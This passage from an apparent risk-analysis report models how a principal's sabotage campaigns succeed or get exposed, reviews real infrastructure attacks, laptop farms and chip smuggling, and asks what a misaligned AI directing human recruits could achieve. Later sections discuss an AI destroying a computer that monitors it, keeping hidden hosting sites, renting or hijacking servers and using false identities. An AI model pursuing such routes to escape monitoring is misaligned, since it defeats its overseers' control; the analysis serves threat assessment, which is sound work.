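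An organiser can also design the operation to survive some failures. Spiderweb's five lorry drivers didn't depend on each other, so losing one lorry didn't stop the other four. If each driver had an 80% chance of arriving, the chance that all five arrived would be 33%, but the chance that at least four did would be 74%. This design suited Ukraine because it wanted to destroy as many bombers as possible, and each airbase was worth attacking by itself. It would not help a principal whose five people each had to do a different step.

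### When a failure ends the campaign

The formula's most important assumption is that the principal can always try again. A *campaign-ending exposure* is a discovery that stops the principal from making further attempts, which is a much bigger loss than the arrest of one recruit.

Call the chance that a failed attempt leads to such an exposure *q*, and suppose that the principal has unlimited recruits and time. Let *S* be its chance of ever succeeding. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), it fails but the campaign survives, and the principal is back where it started, with the same chance *S* as before. So:

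*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives:

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the principal has a 34% chance of ever succeeding, however many people it can recruit. If *q* is 2%, the chance is 72%. The table gives this chance for other invented values.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% |
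| 5% | 72% | 34% | 10% |
| 10% | 85% | 53% | 18% |

When the chance of success and the risk of exposure on each attempt are both small, a principal's chance of succeeding before it is exposed depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. A principal with a 1% chance of success and a 2% risk of exposure does about as well as one with 5% and 10%. Poor recruits therefore do little to hinder a principal whose failures are rarely traced back to it.

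A larger supply of recruits adds little to the chance of success when *q* is high. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 10%, a principal limited to 20 attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding. Unlimited attempts raise this only to 34%, because the campaign will usually have ended before the 20th. With *q* at 2%, removing the limit raises the chance from 55% to 72%.

The capture rate does not appear in the formula. Arrests made before an attack reduce *p*, but arrests made afterwards matter mainly through *q*. Suppose one police force makes an arrest after 90% of failed attempts, but only 2% of those arrests expose enough to end the campaign. Another makes an arrest after 30% of failed attempts, but 30% of its arrests end the campaign. If nothing else can expose the campaign, *q* is 1.8% against the first force and 9% against the second. With *p* at 5%, the principal eventually succeeds 75% of the time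 against the force that makes more arrests and 37% of the time against the one that makes fewer.

Even when arrests don't end a campaign, they can slow it down, which might be enough to prevent the harm if the target is about to move. But a high capture rate is compatible with almost any value of *q*.

### The dance teacher

The network behind the Šiauliai attempts seems to have had a high capture rate and a low *q*, at least for Russia. Lithuania has issued an international warrant for Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban who taught salsa in the Russian city of Petrozavodsk. DW's *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia* (2026), an investigation with three other European broadcasters, found that he recruited people on social media using names including "Dios" ("God"). One of his adverts offered $1,500, plus a bonus for each completed operation.

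N1's *DW*, a Croatian summary of the investigation, reports that Romagoza recruited at least a dozen people and that police have arrested at least nine of them. That is an arrest rate of roughly 75%, if the journalists missed no recruits. One of the nine was Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, a former Colombian soldier who had been trying to join the Ukrainian army. Fakti's *How a Cuban dance teacher organized sabotage for Russia* reports that Romagoza arranged Murillo's flights, lodging and transport without ever meeting him. Police detained Murillo near a Romanian waste plant that he had photographed and was supposed to burn. He denied that he had meant to burn it and said he didn't know whom he was working for, but a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

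Lawyers for the men on trial in Lithuania say their clients thought they were there to frighten a business competitor. Defendants have an obvious reason to say this, but if it's true, the men could have told police little about Russia, though investigators still identified Romagoza.

Briginas said that the organisers, now identified and wanted, "have effectively been eliminated from further criminal activity". Romagoza is still free, and investigators believe he is in Russia. In the spring of 2026 he joined more online groups for Latin Americans looking for work. That doesn't prove he is recruiting again, and all the attacks journalists have linked to him took place between May and September 2024. Exposure may well have made him useless as a handler.

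Russia has continued its campaign after at least 21 foiled plots in Europe, so the chance that any one failure ends the state's whole campaign must be low. The right value of *q* therefore depends on whose campaign it is, because an arrest that ends a handler's campaign may only inconvenience the government he works for.

Exposure can also stop a state's sabotage even when no one catches the people in charge. The American warning to Putin over the parcel explosions may be an example, though the later Bucharest plot suggests that the sabotage only paused.

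### What defenders learn from a failure

So far *p* has stayed the same from one attempt to the next. In practice, a failed attack often shows defenders what to fix.

DHL's head of security told a Vilnius court that the company's precautions before the parcel attacks of July 2024 had been inadequate. The company X-rayed parcels, but the scans had not revealed the devices, according to Kauno diena's *Padegamųjų siuntų byloje apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų*. The parcel in Leipzig caught fire 13 minutes after the delayed plane should have left. DHL tightened its rules afterwards. The company records where each parcel sits in a container, which helped investigators identify which of 140 parcels had started the fire and trace it to Vilnius.

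Officers intercepted the parcel that never ignited and learned from its intact device how the devices worked and how dangerous they were, according to Kauno diena's *Padegamųjų siuntų byloje pradėta vaizdo ir garso įrašų peržiūra*.

Suppose that an attempt's chance of success starts at 5% and, as defenders learn, falls by a tenth after each failure, to 4.5%, then 4.05% and so on. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 36%, compared with 64% if defenders learn nothing. Unlimited attempts raise it only to 40%. If each failure instead halves the next attempt's chance, the principal has just under a 10% chance of ever succeeding, even if no failure ends the campaign.

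Defenders don't always learn that quickly. In Šiauliai, passers-by disturbed the first pair, but only five days later the second pair got close enough to light a fire. Defenders also can't learn from failures they never hear about. The courier who could not find the flat in Vilnius delayed the parcel plot by a month, but no airline or delivery company could have learned from that at the time.

Publishing investigators' findings can help other companies and countries learn from them, but it also reveals them to the principal. The authorities don't always choose the timing. Roonemaa and Grozev (2025) and their partners spent six months investigating the parcel network. When they sent Lithuanian officials a list of questions, the officials publicly named three suspects before the journalists could publish.

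Principals also learn, as the GRU's network apparently did from its test parcels, and can try another method when one fails. A principal that would accept any one of a hundred targets can also move to those where defenders have not yet improved security, but if it needs a particular person dead or a particular machine destroyed, defenders can concentrate on protecting that one target. The principals with the most to gain from one success may therefore see *p* fall fastest.

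Stix and colleagues apply the logic of repeated chances to AI. They expect that people will eventually give advanced AI systems enough access and freedom to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. From then on, they argue, "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the chance of misalignment or malfunction is zero, and society should assume that its luck will run out. But if developers learned from each mishap quickly enough, the total risk could stay well below 100% however many systems they deployed, as it does when each failed attack halves the next one's chance of success. Stix and colleagues reasonably answer that capabilities and permissions keep changing, and that each change alters the risk. Lessons from one system may not apply to its successor, whereas DHL could expect the next parcel to go through the same machines.

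## What cheap attacks on infrastructure have achieved

One fire can cut off power to a whole district, so a power grid seems a good place to look for a single critical act, and a railway can seem almost as fragile. Small groups attacked one or the other in six well-known cases in the United States, France, Germany and Poland between 2013 and January 2026. Most of the attackers got away, at least for a long time, but the people they cut off had their power or trains back within about a week.

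### Who did it and who got away

Only the Polish attack was the work of state proxies. In November 2025 two Ukrainians who, according to the Polish government, were working for Russia tried to blow up a freight train on the line between Warsaw and Lublin. The next day a passenger train carrying 475 people had to brake suddenly because of damage elsewhere on the line. Notes From Poland's *Poland indicts Ukrainian man for assisting in rail sabotage* (2026) reports that both men fled to Belarus and are still at large despite Interpol notices. Polish police detained a third Ukrainian, Volodymyr B., within days. Prosecutors indicted him in November 2026 for helping with the attack, and he could face life in prison.

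Left-wing extremists probably carried out both of the Berlin attacks. A letter claiming responsibility for the first attack, in September 2025, described it as an attack on the companies in the Adlershof technology park. Police are investigating two men and two women and have seized their phones. The four challenged the seizure, and a year after the attack no court had ruled on their challenge (dpa-AFX, *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof*, 2026). A group called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed the second attack, in January 2026. By July the Federal Criminal Police Office had reportedly identified suspects in that attack too, but nothing more about them was public (Mandurino, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, 2026).

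Police have not solved the other three cases, and no public evidence links any of them to a state. Investigators had made no arrests by the fourth anniversary of the December 2022 attack on two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, according to WSOC TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026). They had pursued hundreds of leads in the first year, Sandhills Sentinel's *Sheriff says investigation of 2022 substation attack remains active* (2023) reports, and ABC11 mentions a $25,000 reward. The FBI had not announced an arrest ten years after the April 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California.

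In the French case, a series of fires hit the high-speed rail network hours before the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics. DW's *Olympics* (2024) covers the repairs. French officials suspected the far left but had not ruled out foreign involvement, according to Arab News. In *Sabotages d'infrastructures SNCF en juillet 2024*, Hamelet (2024), a member of the French parliament, asked the interior ministry how the investigation was going. The ministry replied in January 2025 that it was still open.

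The five attacks without a known state sponsor show only what a few people can do to a grid or a railway, not how states handle their recruits. Police didn't prevent any of these attacks, and in most of them spent months or years looking for the people responsible, so arrests can't explain why the damage was limited. The argument for weakness may still be correct that such attackers rarely do strategic harm.

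### Days without power

The January 2026 power cut was the worst in Berlin's post-war history, according to *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), the report of a commission the city's mayor set up afterwards. Its duration was fairly typical of the six attacks.

| Attack | Who was affected | Time to restore service | Damage | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, April 2013 | Almost no customers lost power | Repairs took 27 days | Over $15 million | Pacific Gas & Electric, the owner |
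| Moore County, December 2022 | 45,000 homes and businesses | About five days | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Sandhills Sentinel, ABC11 |
| French railways, July 2024 | 800,000 passengers | Three days | Unclear | DW, Hamelet |
| Berlin, September 2025 | 50,000 households, 2,000 businesses | About two and a half days | Up to €70 million | dpa-AFX, Mandurino |
| Polish railway, November 2025 | 475 people on one train, plus delays | A few days at most | Minor | Notes From Poland |
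| Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 households, 2,200 businesses | Just over four days | Impossible to quantify, says the commission | Broemme and colleagues |

None of these attacks clearly did lasting, strategic harm. The largest estimate in the table, €70 million, equals about 0.2% of what Berlin's government spends in a year, and much of the loss presumably fell on businesses.

The Moore County blackout shut off the breathing device of Karin Zoanelli, who had chronic lung disease. She died, and the authorities ruled her death a homicide. In Berlin, police said an 83-year-old woman died during the January power cut but gave no details of how she died (Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler, 2026, *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck*). The commission reports that nobody was physically harmed, so it is unclear whether the power cut contributed to her death.

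The most lasting public effect in Berlin may have been political. Mandurino reports that the mayor, Kai Wegner, faced heavy criticism for his handling of the blackout and decided not to lead his party into the September election. A government that wanted to weaken Wegner could hardly have planned on this result, since a mayor who handled the same blackout well might have become more popular.

Volcano Group claimed in a letter that it had sabotaged the gas-fired power station at Lichterfelde, and said that "power outages were not the goal". The power station kept running, according to Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf's *Bericht zur Nachbereitung der Krisenbewältigung durch das Bezirksamt* (2026), the review by the affected borough's administration. About 12,000 homes lost their district heating because the pumps that moved the hot water had no electricity. If the group was telling the truth,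 it failed to harm its target and seriously harmed people it had not meant to harm.

### Why the power came back

Grid operators expect equipment to fail. Storms, excavators and worn-out parts cause many more failures than saboteurs do, and preparing for one kind of failure helps with the others. A common rule is the *N−1 criterion*, which requires the network to keep working after losing any one major component. An operator that meets it has some spare capacity and usually more than one way to get power to an area. The operator also needs crews who can make repairs at short notice and a stock of the parts that fail most often.

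The Metcalf attack shows how much spare capacity can matter. It damaged 17 transformers, the machines that change electricity from one voltage to another. The operator rerouted power and asked nearby power stations to produce more. The repairs took almost four weeks, but few people outside the industry noticed.

Berlin was less lucky in January 2026, because a separate backup connection for the area was only half finished. The first cables failed at 5.44am on 3 January. By early afternoon the grid company had a plan for two temporary high-voltage connections, and while crews built them it rerouted power through smaller lines. That restored supply to about 7,000 households by 3.23am the next day and to another 8,000 by that evening. Hospitals had power from the grid or mobile generators within 23 hours. The last 27,000 households waited until the afternoon of 7 January for the temporary connections,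 which were ready a day earlier than planned.

(The borough's review says that the attack cut off "over 35,000" households, but the numbers it gives for each stage add up to 42,000, which is closer to the 45,000 that the commission and the grid company give.)

If each household got its power back at the end of its restoration stage, the average wait was 78 hours, and the households lost about 3.3 million hours of supply in total. Spread over Berlin's roughly two million households, that is a little over an hour and a half each. According to the commission, the average Berlin household was without power for 8.6 minutes in all of 2024. One fire therefore caused about 11 times as much lost supply as all the outages of 2024, though the outage ended in less than five days.

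An attack on power cables in Berlin in October 2026 had a much smaller effect. The city government described it in answers to questions from Kohler and Vallendar (2026), in *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*. Nineteen businesses lost power for 106 minutes, until the grid company connected a mobile generator. In a letter claiming responsibility, the group referred to the January attack and said it wanted to do lasting damage to Berlin's reputation as a place for technology and arms companies. Police don't know who the attackers are.

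Results in North Carolina also varied. Six weeks after the Moore County attack, someone attacked a substation in Randolph County, but no customers lost power, ABC11 reports. The utility Duke Energy has since spent money on its network in Moore County and made it easier to reroute power, so the same attack would probably cause a shorter blackout there today.

Railways depend more on repair crews than power grids do, because trains can't be rerouted as easily as electricity. SNCF, the French national railway company, said its staff worked without a break from the Friday morning of the fires until they finished on Sunday, and it expected no more disruption by Monday. A smaller attack on the line between Rome and Florence during the 2026 Winter Olympics did about €455,000 of damage and delayed trains by over an hour, according to Entrevue's *Sabotage en pleine période olympique*. Italian police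 later arrested seven suspected members of an anarchist network and believe two of them took part directly.

Crews could repair all of this damage, so none of the attacks meets the first condition for a single critical act, which is that its effect must be hard to reverse.

### When repairs could take much longer

Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. A utility that loses one may be able to manage with spare capacity, as at Metcalf, or borrow a replacement from the stocks that American utilities share. But if several failed at once, there might not be enough spares.

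Repair time greatly affects how long attacks can leave a town without power. Suppose a town has two power connections, either of which can supply it alone. Each works for an average of a year before someone disables it, and attacks on one are independent of attacks on the other. If a repair takes four days, each connection is out about 1.1% of the time, and both are out together about 0.012% of the time, or roughly one hour a year. If a repair takes six months, each is out a third of the time, and both are out together for about 40 days a year.

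So when repairs are quick, occasional attacks by unconnected people rarely add up to a major disruption. Someone who wanted both connections out at once would have to coordinate the attacks, which is much harder than organising one fire. Every team would have to succeed, and they would have to act before the first connection was repaired. If an operation needs five people to do their jobs and each is 80% reliable, it fails about two times in three. A larger operation also gives police more recruits to find, and involves more people who might report it. If one team acted early, guards would probably be waiting for the rest.

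Attackers can clearly coordinate on a modest scale. The French attackers hit several rail lines on the same night, although railway workers disturbed one of the teams. The attacks disrupted the journeys of 800,000 people, but repairs took only a weekend because SNCF had the crews and parts it needed. A lasting collapse would require many failures at once and a shortage of replacements, over an area too large for its neighbours to help.

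Outside help was important in Berlin. Ten power units came from North Rhine-Westphalia, on the other side of Germany, and the army helped to distribute fuel. Even so, Broemme and colleagues found that the response had pushed the city to its limit, with less than 3% of its population affected. They warn against predicting the effects of a citywide crisis by scaling up the January experience proportionally. A blackout ten times as large could easily last more than ten times as long for some people, because the generators and fuel might run out and neighbouring regions might need their own. The commission wants every organisation that such a crisis would affect to be able by 2029 to maintain its essential functions for ten days without outside help.

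Failures can also spread through a grid without a saboteur destroying more equipment. In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds after voltage problems unrelated to sabotage. Operators restored most of the supply by the next morning because protective shutdowns had left the power stations and lines mostly undamaged. Even a very large blackout can therefore be short, and it lasts only if equipment that is hard to replace is broken.

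### Did the attackers want more?

This evidence may understate what a small group could do, because the attackers may not have been trying to cause a lasting collapse. Volcano Group said it had not wanted a blackout. The French fires came just before the Olympic opening ceremony, when a single day of chaos would attract the most attention. *Poland charges a Ukrainian helper in Russia's plot* (Zoria, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment of Volodymyr B., Russian intelligence wanted to frighten many people and influence public opinion as well as damage a railway. Attackers who wanted attention and got it had no reason to attempt anything more difficult.

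ICCT attributes 151 incidents in Europe to Russia, and none is known to have disabled a country's infrastructure for long. Most were not serious attempts to do so, which limits what the record can prove about the chance of success. If only five were serious, independent attempts, their failure would be compatible with a chance of success as high as 45% per attempt. With any higher chance, the probability of at least one success by now would have been more than 95%. If all 151 had been such attempts, the same standard would put the upper limit at about 2%.

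A German case from September 2026 is some evidence against the objection. Police arrested a 48-year-old man whom they suspect of a series of attacks on power lines in three states. Federal prosecutors believe he was trying to cause large-scale blackouts, according to dpa-AFX's *Stromnetz* (2026). Police found a notebook in his camper van covering more than 160 past and possible future targets. He allegedly forced units at nearby power stations to shut down at least twice, but the public suffered no harm, so if prosecutors are right about his aim, he fell far short of it.

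He was also working alone, as far as police can tell, so he couldn't have attacked many places at once. His aim is uncertain, but he might have cared more about stopping coal power than about cutting off households. The attacks took place near coal-mining areas, and ZDFheute's *Sabotage des Stromnetzes* reports that Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, thought they were very probably "climate terrorism". In this case, unlike the other six, an arrest probably prevented further attacks. According to the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, the man was still travelling and wanted to continue when two motorway police officers, who were not part of the search, noticed signs of his camp.

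Russia's record is a stronger reply to the objection. Russia had a motive to weaken countries that were arming Ukraine, enough money to pay thousands of recruits, and military engineers who understand power grids and railways, all of which these small groups lacked. It has had since 2022 to try, but most of what it obtained in Europe was arson and vandalism. If cheap recruits could do lasting damage to infrastructure, Russia would probably have managed it at least once.

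The counterargument is that Russia was holding back. If investigators traced a long blackout in Germany or Poland to Moscow, NATO could treat it as an armed attack. It probably would not treat the burning of a shop that way. Some evidence supports such restraint, including the pause in the parcel explosions after an American warning. On this view, the limited damage reflects Russia's fear of war and is very weak evidence of what its recruits could have done.

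But restraint can't explain everything. The two men in Poland apparently meant to derail a freight train on a supply line to Ukraine, which would have been a serious escalation. Poland's security agency says Russia had accepted that people would die in such plots. The explosion near the village of Mika did only minor damage to the floor of the train. The passenger train that braked the next day might have crashed, endangering 475 people, and the attack would then look much less like a failure. Incompetence or luck therefore explains some of the gap between what Russia intended and what it got.

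Ukraine is a better test of restraint, because Russia is already at war there and has no retaliation of this kind left to avoid. Its recruits there have burned hundreds of military vehicles and planted bombs. But when Russia set out to destroy the Ukrainian power grid in October 2022, it relied on missiles and drones. These strikes caused long power cuts across the country in the first three winters of the campaign, but Ukrainian crews kept the grid working with spare parts from abroad.

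This suggests that Russian planners did not think recruits were enough, and that even a state using its armed forces finds it hard to keep a modern grid out of action while people can repair it. It doesn't prove that recruits could not have disabled the grid, because a country that has missiles has little reason to recruit people on Telegram to attack a power station.

I think the restraint argument explains a good part of why Russia has not attempted worse in NATO countries, so its record there shouldn't reassure anyone about a principal that doesn't fear war. But the argument doesn't explain how quickly crews in Berlin and Moore County restored power, which depended on the damage they had to repair.

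## Stealing and hosting computer hardware

An AI needs computers to run, so it has more use for them than for a blackout. It might want a recruit to destroy a machine, steal a device for the data on it, or keep machines running. Only some of these jobs could be a single critical act, meaning one that achieves the AI's aim even if police catch the recruit afterwards.

A recruit who destroys a machine has nothing more to do. But the loss is permanent only if the machine held the sole copy of something or can't be replaced, which is rare. Companies keep backups, and they can buy new servers, even the kind used for AI. A purchase order in one smuggling case was for 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). An AI might gain more by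 destroying a computer that monitored it. Its developers would replace the computer, but that would be too late if the AI needed only an hour without monitoring.

After the recruit leaves the building, somebody still has to read the stolen device, which may be encrypted, and get its contents to the AI. An arrest in the first few hours could therefore prevent the harm, but data theft can be impossible to undo once a copy has gone abroad.

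Thieves often don't need to take a computer to steal the data on it. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas logged in without permission to a laptop belonging to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and stole technical data subject to military export controls. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* also reports that federal agents searched eight locations connected with the scheme that October, months after the theft.

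Keeping machines running takes electricity, a network connection, a place to keep them and a person who avoids arrest and can look after them. The electricity requirement rules out many homes, since a server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, around eight times what an average American household uses. An AI could leave a copy of itself on an unplugged disk without any of this, but the copy would do nothing until somebody ran it.

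There are hardly any known cases of an AI sending people to get hardware, apart from a Florida man whom a chatbot allegedly sent to seize a robot. The closest records come from two crimes in which people handle computers for someone far away.

### Laptops for North Korea

North Korea earns foreign currency by getting its IT workers hired for remote jobs at American companies under false identities. The company mails a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. Someone else lives there and keeps the laptop on and online so that the worker can use it remotely, for example from China. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm.

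One of the largest laptop farms was Christina Chapman's house in Arizona, where agents found more than 90 laptops in October 2023. Her scheme defrauded 309 American companies and brought in over $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Most farms seem to be much smaller. The Justice Department reported that in one week of June 2025 the FBI searched 21 premises in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, an average of six or seven at each. In September 2026 agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices, an average of fewer than five per home, according to the Justice Department (2026).

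Criminal cases give some idea of how long the sites last. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two men who each received 18 months in prison in May 2026. Three men in Georgia pleaded guilty in November 2025, according to the Justice Department. The Record gives the State Department's dates for Chapman.

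| Hosts | Active | Duration | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | 13 months | $15,100 | Justice Department |
| Christina Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | 3 years | Not stated | The Record |
| Three men in Georgia | September 2019 to November 2022 | About 3 years | $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397 | Justice Department |
| Kejia Wang's group of six | 2021 to October 2024 | Up to 4 years | Nearly $700,000 in total | Justice Department |
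| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | About 4 years | $89,000 | Justice Department |

Most of these schemes lasted for years, but the sample leaves out farms that nobody has found, some of which may have run for longer. It probably also leaves out farms that the FBI closed within weeks, because prosecutors have less reason to bring a case over two laptops. The dates are also for whole schemes, not single houses, and a scheme can stop for reasons other than discovery.

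Arrests are a poor measure of how long a hosting site lasts. The FBI's search of Knoot's home in August 2023 ended his part in the scheme, but prosecutors didn't charge him until a year later. Chapman remained free for seven months after agents took her laptops. Whoever relies on the machines loses them on the day of the search, whatever happens to the host.

The operators abroad mostly escape. In October 2026 prosecutors in Ohio announced charges against 14 people over a scheme that had run since 2019. The two Americans were under arrest and the other twelve were at large, according to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*. In the Wang case, American authorities caught two of the ten people charged, both of them US nationals living in New Jersey. (VOA adds that the Justice Department didn't say whether anyone had been arrested in the Texas searches, which were a separate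 operation.)

Official statements rarely explain what first led agents to a particular house. For the Texas operation, the Justice Department credits close work with private companies and mentions that the security firm CrowdStrike monitors its customers' networks for North Korean workers. This kind of detection is possible because the employers own the laptops and can see some of what happens on them.

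North Korea finds hosts much as Russia finds arsonists. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) summarises an FBI warning that recruiters look for Americans in financial difficulty and often pretend to be foreigners who need a temporary presence in the United States. Some hosts are therefore unwitting, at least at first. The FBI also says the North Koreans have hired people to go to hosts' homes and intimidate them. A distant operator has little control over someone who keeps its machines at home, and an AI would have the same problem.

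### AI chips for China

Chip smugglers move much more valuable hardware. The United States requires a licence to export its advanced AI chips to China, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to evade that rule. The prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user, and then had servers repackaged and sent to China. About $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Police arrested two of the three. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, pleaded not guilty.

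In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to get servers to China. The Los Angeles Times reports that his company allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, and that the indictment relies on bank records and emails.

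In smaller cases, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025, and in March 2026 they charged three more with trying to send chips through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. These bring the total to eleven people in four American cases within a year. Taiwan indicted another nine in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

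If the allegations are true, most of these arrests came well after the hardware had reached its buyers. Lui's shipments date mainly from 2023 and 2024. Arresting him doesn't switch off a server in China, where the buyer has premises and electricity and is out of the FBI's reach. Delivery can seem like the only critical step to a smuggler because someone in a safe place has already arranged everything that happens afterward. An AI would have to arrange that too, or find a government or company willing to do it.

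Even a safe buyer has to keep the machines working. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, an Nvidia spokesman told Maruccia that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that building a data centre from smuggled ones is difficult and risky. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Buyers who pay hundreds of millions of dollars presumably expect the servers to work, and they can afford engineers to maintain them.

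### Why theft would be harder

Both records probably make stolen hardware look easier to keep than it would be. Laptop farms and chip smuggling earn enough to pay hosts and brokers for years. VOA reports an FBI estimate that the North Korean government receives 85% to 90% of what its workers earn, which leaves 10% to 15% for everyone else involved. A single stolen server earns money only if somebody sells it or finds paying work for it.

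Both crimes also look like ordinary business. Employers mail the laptops because they think they are sending them to a new employee. Server makers in the smuggling cases were paid and had paperwork naming a permitted customer, so they had no loss to report. By contrast, a company whose server is stolen from a locked room usually knows within hours, and police can start looking before the thief has the server running.

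The comparison with laptop farms could overstate the risk of detection for hardware that a front company bought legally. Employers can monitor their own laptops, which helps the FBI find the farms, but no outside owner would be looking for the front company's machines. That gives an AI with money a reason to buy machines, but it doesn't help one that steals them.

### Twenty sites

If police have a 10% chance each month of discovering a site where someone is hosting machines, the site has a 28% chance of surviving a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28) and lasts ten months on average. Every scheme in the table of hosts lasted longer than ten months, so 10% may be too high for laptop farms, though it could easily be too low for stolen servers.

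If a principal has 20 sites and police discover each one independently, the chance that at least one is still running after a year is 99.9% (1 − 0.718²⁰). On these numbers, the principal could lose most of its hosts and still almost certainly have a machine running.

The AI may need more than one machine, however. On average, between five and six of the 20 sites would remain. If the AI needed at least ten to do anything useful, its chance of still having enough would be about 3%. If it never replaced the lost sites, the chance that at least one survived for three years would be 37%.

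The sites are also unlikely to be independent. Wang supervised at least five other hosts, and his group used the same few shell companies and bank accounts. Separate groups can be connected too. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold false identities to IT workers, helped run at least three farms, and one of his customers asked for a laptop to be sent from one of those farms to Chapman's, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024). The FBI reached more than 40 homes in Texas within five days, which suggests it had found links between them. It may instead have located them one at a time and waited to act.

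Suppose that each discovery has a 5% chance of leading police to all the remaining sites through a shared payment, account or supplier. The table compares the chance that at least one site is running after a year.

| Number of sites | Independent | 5% chance that a discovery exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 81% | 69% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 23% |

Adding sites helps if they are independent, but if they are linked, adding more than a certain number hurts. With 20 sites, police would normally find about 14 in a year, and each discovery would give them another chance to find the link. This is the same risk of campaign-ending exposure, but here the principal faces it even when everything is going well, because hosting gives police something to find every month.

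North Korea can survive such an exposure because its government is outside the US and can recruit new hosts. Researchers expected the disruption from the Texas searches to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. An AI, however, might be running on the machines police seized, and if it had no copy elsewhere, it couldn't recruit new hosts.

### Renting and hijacking

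An AI that needed computing power would have little reason to start by stealing hardware, because cloud companies rent out the same kinds of servers by the hour and supply the building, electricity and engineers. The AI would need money and an account, but it wouldn't need anyone to move equipment. It could also hijack other people's computers, as criminals have done for years to mine cryptocurrency.

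Renting cloud servers and hijacking other people's servers are both risky for the AI. A cloud company can suspend an account in minutes and keeps records of who paid for it. The owner of a hijacked server may notice that it has slowed down or that the electricity bill has gone up. But the AI could lose a rented server without losing a recruit, and it could move to another provider much faster than a recruit could move a rack of equipment to another house.

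People might still be useful to an AI for opening accounts. Didenko allegedly managed as many as 871 false identities and supplied accounts on job sites and money-transfer services, so there is already a market for this. Someone who lends an AI his name does far less than a host and has no machines at home for police to seize, so the record of laptop farms is little help in estimating how long he would avoid arrest.

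Physical theft matters much less to the question of what AI-directed operatives could do because an AI could rent computing power instead. It could still do so if police caught every hardware thief on the first day, or if its recruits were too incompetent to steal a server. Recruits would matter more for obtaining data from a machine that can't be reached through a network, where one success might be enough. They would also matter if cloud companies had cut the AI off and it had nowhere else to run. By then, though, the authorities would probably know about the AI and be searching for its machines, so its hosts would be unlikely to keep operating for as long as Chapman did.

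## What changes when the one giving orders is an AI

Much of a handler's work is writing messages and sending money, and an AI can do both. But a Russian handler can also rely on a state's budget, workshops and trained officers, and on a border that foreign police can't cross. The table compares Russia with a misaligned AI that no person or government is helping.

| Feature | Russia | Misaligned AI acting alone |
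|---|---|---|
| Handler time | Limited by staff numbers | Much better |
| Languages | Needs people who speak them | Better |
| Money | State budget | Worse, though simple jobs are cheap |
| Equipment | Can make it and smuggle it | Much worse |
| Trained helpers | Officers, former soldiers, gangs | Much worse |
| Safe territory | Yes | None that it controls |
| Tolerance of failure | High, because failed attacks can still spread fear | Depends on its aim |
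| Tolerance of exposure | High | Probably low |

The evidence is strongest for handler time. It is weakest for exposure, because there is no known case of an AI running a network of saboteurs.

### Many conversations at once

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest evidence that an AI could do a handler's talking. AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy questions in text chats. The people included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for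 Save the Children.

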